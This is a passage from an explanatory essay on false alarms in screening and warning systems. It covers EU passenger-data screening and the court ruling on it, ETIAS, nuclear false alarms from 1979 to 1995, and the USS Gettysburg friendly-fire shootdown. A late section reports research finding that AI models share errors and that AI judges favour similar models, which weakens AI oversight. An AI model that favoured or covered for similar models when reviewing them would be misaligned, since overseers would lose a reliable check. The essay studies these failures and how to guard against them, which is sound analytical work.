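The first two rows are the Commission's figures, and the third is calculated from them. The Court of Justice of the European Union later described the share of incorrect matches as at least five out of six people in both years, which slightly overstates the 2019 figure.

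The share of flags that reviewers reject can differ from the share that are false. In the worked example, the officer rejects 94% of flags, although 99% are false. Most of the people whom European reviewers passed on may also have been innocent. If 1 passenger in 10,000 were involved in terrorism or serious crime, the 2019 figures would imply that at most about 9% of those passed on were true cases. The base rate could be much higher, because the directive covers drug trafficking and money laundering as well as terrorism. The statistics that the directive requires wouldn't settle the question, because states must report at least how many passengers' data they collected and exchanged and how many passengers they identified for further examination, but needn't report what the examinations found.

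*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that a system with 99.9% accuracy would produce 500,000 false positives a year in the EU, which implies roughly 500 million passengers. The real system appears to have been less accurate. In 2019, reviewers rejected flags on about 0.48% of passengers. At that rate, 500 million passengers would produce 2.4 million false positives.

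The Commission presents the low percentages as evidence that the system is well targeted, and it gives examples of success. In one, the criteria picked out someone who might have been travelling to a terrorist training camp, and investigators later confirmed that the person was involved in a violent extremist organisation. The EDPB, the EU's data protection board, replied that a small number of case studies must be weighed against the mass of data processed. The examples show that the system can find people the police would otherwise have missed, but they give little indication of how many innocent people it flags for each such person.

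### What the Court required

The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's version of the law. In June 2022, the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly (case C-817/19). It found that the false positives limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, and that its suitability depended essentially on the human check that follows the automated one.

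Each unit must give the reviewers who carry out that check clear and objective criteria, and must keep records of their reviews. It may not refer a person to the authorities if the review finds nothing to support a reasonable suspicion, or if the match looks discriminatory. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result where appropriate, and they may not base a decision that significantly affects someone on the automated result alone. A traveller must also be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to go to court, though she needn't see the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure.

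The Court also limited the automated stage. Units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert, not with other data an intelligence agency holds. The criteria must take account of exonerating circumstances, which have a likelihood ratio below 1 in the earlier formula, as well as incriminating ones. Units must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives.

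The Court said the directive rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, because it requires the criteria to be set in advance. It worried that nobody might be able to tell why such a system had flagged a traveller, so the officer could not check the match properly and the traveller could not challenge it. The ruling does not ban all machine learning. Wernick and colleagues report a view that a self-learning system could comply if people can understand it and intervene. They add that the EU's AI Act allows self-learning systems in law enforcement under certain conditions, though the Court's limits may still prevail.

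Critics thought the Court had been too lenient. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* argues that an error rate of five in six should have been enough to show that the automated analysis is unsuitable. The error rate alone doesn't show this, since the system in the worked example catches 99 of 100 dangerous travellers even though 99% of its flags are false. Wernick and colleagues raise an objection that is harder to answer. They argue that the Court relied on human review without dealing with the low base rate, and that it never defined a "true positive". So a unit can follow the ruling and still not know whether 5% or 50% of the people it passes on are involved in a crime.

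### ETIAS

The EU's planned European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) would screen visitors who don't need a visa. They would apply for permission before travelling, and its software would compare their answers with databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If the software found a match, an officer in a national unit would have to process the application by hand.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) forbids the unit from making any automatic decision based on a match with the risk indicators. An officer must assess each case individually, and the system must record who made the assessment, what data they used and their reasons. The officer has less freedom with database matches, and the regulation requires refusal for two categories of them.

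There is no evidence yet from ETIAS of how well this works. In August, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported an indefinite delay. By mid-October there was still no launch date and a start in 2026 was unlikely, according to *ETIAS* (Rowland, 2026). The agency developing the system has said it will permit AI in it. *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes an agency report under which AI tools alone could process a decision to identify someone as a risk. That would be hard to reconcile with the regulation if the decision followed from a risk indicator.

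Statewatch also reports that the system's fundamental rights board gave nationality and city of residence as examples of indicators agencies must not use, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. Leaving them out may make the remaining indicators less predictive, less discriminatory or both. The delay gives the EU time to measure this by running the proposed indicators silently and publishing how many flags each one raises.

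### How a false flag follows a traveller

The chemist from the first section, whose name and birth date match those of a suspect's associate, is one of the 500 harmless people whom the reviewer in the worked example fails to clear. When she lands, officers take her aside, search her bags and question her for three hours. They find nothing but note in her file only that they stopped her.

Suppose she then applies to enter another country, and it refuses her because of that file. The refusal may hurt her more than the questioning did, especially if she has a job waiting. Under ETIAS the officer can also see linked application files, so the reasoning behind an earlier mistake may influence the next decision. If an agency also puts her on a list, other software will treat her as an exact match with a known suspect, even though the original resemblance was weak. In ETIAS, some listings would require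 the officer to refuse her.

Sharing the chemist's file can cause the same evidence to be counted twice. In the worked example, a traveller whose match the officer has confirmed has a 15% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a second country receives that estimate with a note that an officer confirmed the match, and treats the note as new evidence. The confirmation had a likelihood ratio of 18, so counting it again raises the estimate to 76%. If inspections find evidence on 80% of dangerous travellers, the chemist's clean result should instead have lowered the estimate to about 3%.

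Under EU law, a state may send passenger records outside the EU only case by case, to fight terrorism and serious crime, and the country that receives them normally needs permission to pass them on. It may do so without permission if there is a specific and actual threat and permission can't be obtained in time. The European Commission found in 2020 that eight member states had not fully copied the conditions for this exception into their own laws. Complying with these rules wouldn't prevent double counting, which depends on what the record contains. Each shared file should identify the original evidence and include the results of every later inspection, so that the receiving country can recognise evidence it has already counted.

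### When a second look is cheap

The border agencies' main argument for tolerating many false flags is that most of them impose little burden. This is a good argument when applied to the first review of a flag. If each review in the worked example takes five minutes, an agency spends about 840 hours reviewing flags, or a little over nine hours for each dangerous traveller it passes on. Most harmless travellers who are flagged never learn that anyone looked at their booking. The Commission similarly argues that the safeguards limit how many people's data go to other authorities.

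Screening is harder to justify for the 500 harmless people who go on to an inspection. If 100 travellers in a million are dangerous, the agency inspects between five and six innocent people for every dangerous one. If only 10 are dangerous, it inspects 56. Under the invented costs in the previous section, including the traveller's own losses, stopping someone is worthwhile only when the probability that they are dangerous is above 2%. Inspections are therefore worthwhile in the first case, where the PPV after review is 15%, but fall just short in the second, where it is 1.8%.

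A poor review lowers the PPV, much as a low base rate does. Suppose the officer is rushed, or trusts the software too much, and clears only half of the false flags. With 100 dangerous travellers in a million, about 5,000 harmless people go on to an inspection, and the PPV is again about 1.8%. A flag at the boarding gate does more harm still, because even a correct review may make the traveller miss her flight.

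It also matters whether the same people are flagged every time. If the software flags a random 1% of harmless travellers on each trip, someone who takes 20 flights a year has about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. If it always flags the same 1%, because of their names or where their families live, anyone in that group who takes 20 flights a year is flagged 20 times, and everybody else is never flagged. The false-positive rate is 1% in both cases. An agency should therefore report repeat flags separately, and check whether an officer has already cleared the traveller on the same evidence.

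Reducing false flags also involves some loss of privacy. The Commission accepts that a false positive intrudes more on a traveller's rights than storing her record does, since an officer may never see a stored record. It uses this to defend keeping everyone's records for five years, because the units need a large sample of ordinary travel to refine their criteria. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that five years is the right period. An agency could test that by refining its criteria on one, two and five years of old records and comparing the false flags each version produces.

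The public may tolerate more false flags than critics expect. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that people would accept a false-positive rate of 14.7% in air travel and 9.7% in sea travel. At 14.7%, a million harmless air travellers would receive 147,000 false flags. The researchers suggest that unusually high trust in Finnish authorities may explain the result, but they question how well people can weigh privacy harms that fall on somebody else. Someone who expects a false flag to mean a few minutes of unseen checking might well answer differently after missing a flight or being turned away. Agencies that want to rely on public consent should publish how often false flags lead to each of these outcomes.

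## Confirming a warning with independent evidence

A second sensor is most useful when whatever caused a false alarm in the first is unlikely to cause one in the second. Missile warning applies this idea through dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must both indicate an attack before officers believe a warning. In the American system, satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars detect the missile itself.

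Hart and Goldwater describe how a Soviet attack would have appeared in 1980. Infrared satellites would detect the burning motors shortly after launch, and the heat patterns would resemble those of known Soviet missiles. Coastal radars would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes of launch. Other radars would find intercontinental missiles several minutes later, and one more would track them near the end of their flight. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves time for both satellites and radars to report. A missile from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner, and could destroy radars and command posts before the remaining evidence arrives.

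Few harmless things cause false warnings from both satellites and radar. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket flame to a satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. The rocket body that caused a false radar warning in October 1979 was falling out of orbit, so it had no launch flame for a satellite to detect.

Operators also have to assess the two kinds of evidence separately. If the satellite crew tells the radar crew that missiles are coming, the radar crew may accept an echo it would otherwise have dismissed. The radar crew can still use the satellite report to decide where to search, as long as it requires as strong an echo as usual.

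Radar that detects no missile is also evidence against an attack, but only once a real missile would have come into view. If the radar would detect 99% of real missiles by a certain minute, detecting nothing by then cuts the odds of an attack to about a hundredth of what they were. Officers may have to choose their first responses before radar can provide this evidence.

The system can't always provide both infrared and radar evidence. According to Hayes, the American instruction of 2011 gives infrared or radar coverage a green rating if it reaches at least 75% of a defined threat area, so up to a quarter of the area may lack one of the two. For theatre missiles, a green rating requires two infrared satellites to view the whole area from different angles. That helps officers locate a missile and recognise a misleading reflection, but both satellites still rely on infrared light. The network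 sends each report over a fast line and a slower, more robust one, and the receiving computer deletes the duplicate so that one detection isn't mistaken for two.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose a satellite system and a radar network each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will raise one on the same day once in a million days, or about every 2,700 years. Now suppose that 5% of each system's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a fault in a shared computer. They will then both raise false alarms on the same day about once in 20,000 days, or roughly every 54 years.

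Suppose an attack happens on one day in 10,000 and each system independently detects 99% of attacks.

| | Independent errors | 5% of false alarms share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a false agreement | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Likelihood ratio when both systems agree | about 980,000 | about 19,000 |
| Probability of an attack when both agree | 99% | 66% |

In the earlier bomber example, the threshold for firing was 91%. An officer who wrongly assumed independence would think the evidence was strong enough to justify firing, even though there was a one-in-three chance that nobody had attacked.

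Better sensors alone would hardly help, because nearly all the simultaneous false alarms come from the shared cause. Even if engineers removed nine-tenths of the false alarms specific to each system, both systems would still raise false alarms on about one day in 20,000. Requiring both alarms to start within ten minutes of each other would remove most coincidences, but a shared fault tends to affect both systems at once. A third system would help only if the shared cause didn't affect it too.

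The true share is unknown because false agreements are too rare to count. It is more practical to look for what the two chains have in common, such as power supplies, software, message lines, test procedures and the expectations of the people on duty. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 started in computers and message equipment that several command posts relied on.

### November 1979: a simulated attack

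On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared in the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Simulated data had entered the live system, and every command post received it as if it had come from the sensors.

Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the simulation's display matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Asking whether the pattern made sense would therefore have made the alarm more convincing. The alarm was exposed as false because the warning sensors themselves had detected no launches.

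According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the data ran for three minutes, and eight minutes after it first appeared, NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD instead concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that nobody convened a missile attack conference. By the time the alarm was over, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

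A famous story about the alarm may describe a different night. Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and wrote that Brzezinski received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before he planned to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. But Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, links the call to June 1980 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), and the figure of 2,200 looks like the strings of 2s that appeared on screens then.

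The cause is also partly uncertain. Press reports said somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the data came from software simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers. The U.S. Space Force likewise describes a software test, which was supposed to use an off-line backup system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

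NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that this should prevent the same kind of alarm. In *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (1979), the Soviet leader called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". In its draft reply, the Pentagon called the Soviet message inaccurate and unacceptable.

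### June 1980: a faulty chip

On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and a backup command post's display briefly showed 9,000. Officers recognised the fault and took no action. The fault came back on 3 June and lasted much longer. Podvig reconstructed the night from declassified documents, which disagree about some details.

| Eastern time | What happened on 3 June |
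|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:29 | SAC tells the crews to shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
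| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

If the missiles had been real, there would have been very little time. During another false alarm, about a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, Brzezinski's military assistant William Odom wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

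Hart and Goldwater report that officers on 3 June soon decided the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. SAC could check the sensors because it had one display fed directly by the satellites and coastal radars, as well as the one fed by NORAD. But Podvig notes that the direct display covered only submarine missiles, so when 2,020 intercontinental missiles appeared at 2:31, SAC had only NORAD's data on them.

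It's less clear why the alarm continued for half an hour. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, because such a conference sets off real military preparations. This conference led to the Pacific aircraft taking off, which Hart and Goldwater say happened after NORAD formally reported that there was no threat.

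On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) told Carter that a program change meant to recognise a repeat did not immediately do so. SAC's crews started their engines again, although everyone now knew the system could send false numbers. SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the Pentagon ended its conference.

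A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents is usually blamed for NORAD's false warnings, but it doesn't explain all of them. NORAD constantly checked its lines with messages in the format of an attack warning, so the chip's stray 2s looked like missiles. Those 2s don't explain the warning of 9,000 missiles in May or the display of 6 missiles on 6 June. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, also told Carter that NORAD hadn't been able to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

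Several of the changes made NORAD's messages easier to check. NORAD stopped testing its lines with messages that looked like attack warnings, and installed a display that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered forces not to move in response to warning data unless the sensors directly confirmed the threat.

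### September 1983: sunlight and five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that had to validate such reports. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) guess that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The Sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up for this near the autumn equinox.

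Ground radars could give Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes to decide what to do. The satellites were meant to extend that to perhaps 30, so waiting for radar confirmation would use up the extra time.

Petrov thought the United States would begin a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. The radars would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of radar detections became stronger evidence as time passed. The argument about five missiles was weaker because it depended on an assumption about American strategy. It would have failed if the United States had begun with a small strike, or if the satellite had missed most of the launches.

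Petrov reported the alarm as false. The computers may already have sent it to the General Staff, since he later recalled the staff calling him for information. Forden and colleagues mention no movement of Soviet forces.

The common claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war is true only if Soviet leaders were ready to launch missiles on a satellite warning alone. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm first. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Podvig said the standard Soviet and Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on home territory before launching. If so, the worst likely result was a preliminary command preparing the forces to retaliate. Petrov could not know what his superiors would do. Investigators later questioned his conduct, and he believed they wanted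 a scapegoat for equipment that had gone into service too early.

From the following year, the Soviet Union apparently kept a satellite over the Atlantic that could view the American missile fields from a very different angle. Both satellites used infrared, but a reflection that dazzled one would miss the other. Later hardware and software changes also filtered out such reflections.

### January 1995: a research rocket

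On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar in north-western Russia detected it but couldn't immediately identify it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The rocket's path resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. Russian planners feared that a single Trident exploding at high altitude could blind their radars before a larger attack, so Petrov's reasoning about small numbers would have done little to reassure them.

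Norway had notified foreign embassies in December, giving a launch window of nearly four weeks. Either the notice never reached the radar crews, or nobody realized that this rocket would be much bigger than the 600 or so launched from the site before. The crews had to rely on tracking the rocket instead, and within minutes they saw that it was heading away from Russia.

It is much harder to establish how far the response went. Yeltsin said publicly that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to talk to his military leaders. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says Russian nuclear forces went on alert. In an account collected by Russia Matters, a former CIA official calls the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. The former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov agrees that the alert reached the briefcase, but writes that it reportedly never reached the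 launch crews. Podvig doubts that the alert went beyond the command centre of the early-warning army, finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

Some of the Russian sources had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had damaged the army's reputation, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that Yeltsin was reminding the West of his nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system also wanted to show how useful they were, because another branch was trying to take over the system. None of the accounts describes a technical fix afterwards.

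### Safeguards or luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because trained people had recognised the bad data and prevented any irrevocable step. Brown made much the same case to Carter, saying that he expected more false alerts but trusted "human safeguards" to contain them. In all four incidents, people compared the flag with other evidence or with what they expected a real attack to look like, and nobody launched a nuclear weapon.

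According to the National Security Archive, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* that the alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a more tense period in relations with Moscow. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting deeper problems in their organisations, and so persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him.

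The coincidence Sagan describes was quite possible. If the Soviet training launches of March 1980 had taken place on the night of 3 June, SAC's officers would have checked their direct display and seen real launches. They might still have worked out what was happening, but their quickest check would have seemed to confirm the false warning.

The safeguards did help, though. The direct display, which was part of the design, let SAC question NORAD's numbers within minutes. Commanders also learned something between the alarms, since NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980. But SAC started engines again on 6 June, which is evidence against the view that people naturally become more sceptical once they know a system is faulty.

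The disagreement is partly about what counts as close. The GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements could be true even if Hart and Goldwater are right that war was never near.

Four peaceful outcomes are too few to show how dangerous such alarms are. If each alarm had carried a 20% chance of war, there would still have been a 41% chance that all four ended peacefully. The 147 American conferences on possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980 are weak evidence about the most dangerous cases, because most of them never came near a dangerous response. If each conference had carried a 2% chance of war, the chance of getting through them all would have been only about 5%. That is evidence against an average risk as high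 as 2%, but the few that came near a dangerous response could have been much riskier than average.

The surviving record of nuclear false alarms is biased towards those that were caught, because one that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. Governments keep many of the files secret, and much of what is known about the Soviet case comes from Petrov's own account. The documents are good evidence of how the failures began and which checks caught them, but we can't use them to estimate how often the same checks would fail.

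### When software combines the sensors

In June 1980, SAC's officers could compare one display with another. They might not have been able to do so if software had combined everything into a single verdict. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the officers had seen a sophisticated AI system's assessment that night instead of the random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped, because its officers might not have known how the system reached its conclusion either.

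Richter and Tom say that combining data from several sensors, known as sensor fusion, can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep the system working if a sensor fails, and speed up missile detection. A faint heat source and a faint radar echo may each be too weak to report, but together they may be worth a closer look.

A combined score can also conceal a disagreement. Suppose a program multiplies the likelihood ratios from a satellite and a radar. In one case each gives 100, for a product of 10,000. In another, the satellite gives 50,000, but the radar, which should have detected the missile by now, gives only 0.2. The product is again 10,000, so an officer who sees only that number can't tell the two cases apart. An officer who sees both ratios and applies dual phenomenology would accept the first warning and reject the second. A satellite dazzled by sunlight would produce roughly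 the second pattern.

The remedy is to assess the satellite and radar data separately before combining them, and to show all three results. The operator can then require each sensor to pass its own threshold before the most dangerous responses, however high the combined score is. Machine learning doesn't remove the need for this, because a program can learn how sensors' ordinary errors overlap but will have few or no past examples of the rare faults that affect all the sensors.

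Richter and Tom think China probably lacks dual phenomenology safeguards, even though it has built the radars and infrared satellites they require. They point to the Chinese military's emphasis on fast reaction, its researchers' work on sensor fusion, and Chinese analysts' optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. In one study they cite, people linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang tried to make detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors.

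Three kinds of evidence would make dual phenomenology in China seem more likely: signs that fused results only advise decision-makers and are not the basis for using nuclear weapons, AI that assesses each type of sensor separately, and more talk from Chinese leaders about the danger of false alarms. Few of these signs have been found in Chinese military journals and discussions.

The assessment is plausible, but it relies on published writing about a secret system. Research on fusion is weak evidence by itself. Hayes notes that the main American ground station for infrared satellites also fuses data into reports, and the United States still has separate radars to check them. Engineers are also more likely to publish a new detection method than the rules for nuclear launch. Separate assessments for each sensor would be the most informative of the three signs, because they would show whether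 the sensors agree, which a single fused verdict does not.

Cruise missiles and bombers are hard to confirm this way in any country, because they give off much less heat than ballistic missiles and satellites may not detect them. Richter and Tom think Chinese work on detecting these weapons is mainly for air and missile defence, not for deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons before an attack lands.

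### Several AI models reading the same evidence

An operator might ask three AI analysts to examine the same satellite data and treat the warning as confirmed if they all agree. This would protect against a random error by one of them. But if the sensor has registered sunlight as a rocket flame, all three could read its data correctly and still be wrong about the attack.

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would match about 33% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think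 Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Models used as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves, which is a reason to be careful about having one model review another's flags.

These experiments didn't involve missile warnings, and the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. An operator needs to know how often the second model also flags harmless cases that the first has flagged. In the earlier example of a million travellers, a flagged traveller had only about a 1% chance of being a real threat. If a second model with the same error rates and independent errors also flags the traveller, that chance rises to about 50%. If the second model repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance rises only to about 2%.

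Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap in their errors, but giving the models different evidence should help more. One model could assess only the satellite data and another only the radar data, without access to each other's verdicts. They might still share a tendency from training, such as classifying ambiguous activity in a crisis as hostile. The operator can test for this by giving both models recordings of past false alarms, including sunlit clouds, falling rocket bodies and simulated attacks, and counting how many both models flag as real attacks.

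## Matching the response to the evidence and withdrawing a false alarm

A commander who isn't sure whether a flag is true can still respond usefully. The best responses at that stage are easy to undo and hard for the other side to see, and they leave more time to find out what is happening. Few responses do well on all three. The table gives rough ratings for responses to a missile warning.

| Response | If the alarm is false | Visible to the rival? | Time gained |
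|---|---|---|---|
| Check another sensor | Nothing to undo | No | None, but the result may settle the matter |
| Send crews to their aircraft | The crews walk back | Possibly | A few minutes, if the bombers have to leave later |
| Send the bombers up | The bombers land again | Yes | Hours |
| Order a missile strike for later | Harmless only if the cancellation arrives | Probably not | Hours or more |
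| Fire missiles now | Nobody can recall them | Yes | None |

Sending the bombers up is less reversible than it looks. They can land within the hour, but if the rival has put its missiles on alert in the meantime, landing the bombers may not calm anyone down. A visible response can also help, though. A warship that radios an unidentified aircraft reveals very little, and a friendly pilot can answer.

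An action may also be reversible for the person who orders it but not for somebody else. On 28 April 2025, the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* turned and sped up to avoid a ballistic missile in the Red Sea. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), nobody had announced the turn, and sailors in the hangar were already moving a fighter jet. The ship could return to its course, but the jet had rolled into the sea. The Navy mainly blamed the jet's brakes, though it found that proper communication would probably have kept the jet tied down.

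The easiest way to gain time in border screening is to start early, while an officer can still settle a doubt about a document with a phone call.

### When to wait

Waiting is the right choice when the expected value of the next piece of evidence exceeds the harm from delay. The value of evidence is the amount by which it lowers the expected harm from the decision, so evidence has no value if the commander would do the same thing whatever it turned out to be.

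Suppose a warship's radar shows an unknown contact that is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet. Shooting down the jet would do 100 units of harm, and letting a missile hit the ship would do 500. If the captain fires at once, she will certainly stop a missile, so the expected harm is half of 100, or 50. She can instead spend ten seconds on a radio call, which a friendly pilot answers 90% of the time and a missile never answers. If she hears an answer, she holds fire, and otherwise she shoots. That leaves a 5% chance of shooting down a jet, for an expected harm of 5, which is 45 less than if she fires at once.

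The ten-second delay would make a missile harder to stop. If it lowers her chance of stopping one by 4 percentage points, the expected loss from the delay is 0.5 × 0.04 × 500 = 10, and she should make the call. If nobody answers, the chance that the contact is a jet drops to about 9%. A second call on another channel would then have an expected benefit of only about 8, while the expected loss from another ten-second delay would be about 18, so she should fire.

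If the contact is very close, a ten-second delay might lower her chance of stopping a missile by 30 points. The loss from the delay would then be 75, so under the rule she should fire without calling, even though she may well be shooting at a friendly aircraft. A cruise missile flying at an airliner's speed covers 30 kilometres in about two minutes, so a captain can reach this point quickly. She won't have time to work through probabilities and will probably follow the default set by her orders and training. The crew therefore has to protect friendly aircraft mostly beforehand, by learning when they are due back and making sure the equipment that identifies them works.

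### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Truman* and the ships sailing with it. The carrier had launched strikes against Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and missiles earlier than expected. Early on 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier. The crew of the first ejected just before the missile hit. The second crew tried to outrun a missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

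The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown" and that the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship hadn't helped plan the night's strikes, and some of the crew didn't understand when the aircraft would leave and return. According to Marine Corps Times, observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

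The crew also believed that two systems for recognising friendly aircraft were working, but both had been failing for weeks. One was IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The other was Link 16, a data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions. A new shift had just come on duty and, according to The Washington Times (2025), didn't know about the IFF fault.

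Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the same Aegis combat system, discussed the shootdown in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in February 2025. He writes that ships under attack that night had to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". This default is dangerous when the identification equipment is unreliable. Suppose again that a contact is equally likely to be a missile or a jet. If IFF normally shows a reply from 99% of friendly jets, the absence of a reply raises the probability of a missile to 99%. If a fault hides half the replies, the probability rises to only 66%, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will still think it is 99%.

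There was plenty of evidence that the jets were friendly. The investigators refer to "multiple data points", and Eyer, who wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources, gives examples. One operator received a friendly IFF reply, but the ship then shut down part of its radar so that a helicopter could land. When the radar found the jet again, the crew labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but he seems to have reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the ship's software. Somebody on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

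Eyer writes that IFF replies, Link 16 positions and reports of radar emissions could all get stuck in the same command software. If he is right, several apparently independent ways of recognising a friend shared one weak point, like the two warning systems in the previous section. The ship's automatic safeguard had the same weakness, because it blocks a shot at an aircraft only if a valid IFF reply gets through. In The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy officer says the IFF problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

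The error continued after the first shot. Marine Corps Times reports that the strike group's lawyer saw friendly markings on the supposed missile at 11:25 p.m. Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have halted the firing on the admiral's behalf, didn't order a halt until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. That was too late to help the second crew, because the cruiser had fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The ship also tracked a third friendly jet but didn't fire at it.

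The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Under the waiting rule, the next piece of evidence was very valuable, and someone already had it. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group, so its crew had little practice passing on such evidence. Anyone who has evidence that a target is friendly should say so aloud and keep repeating it until the person who controls the weapons answers.

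### Expecting an attack

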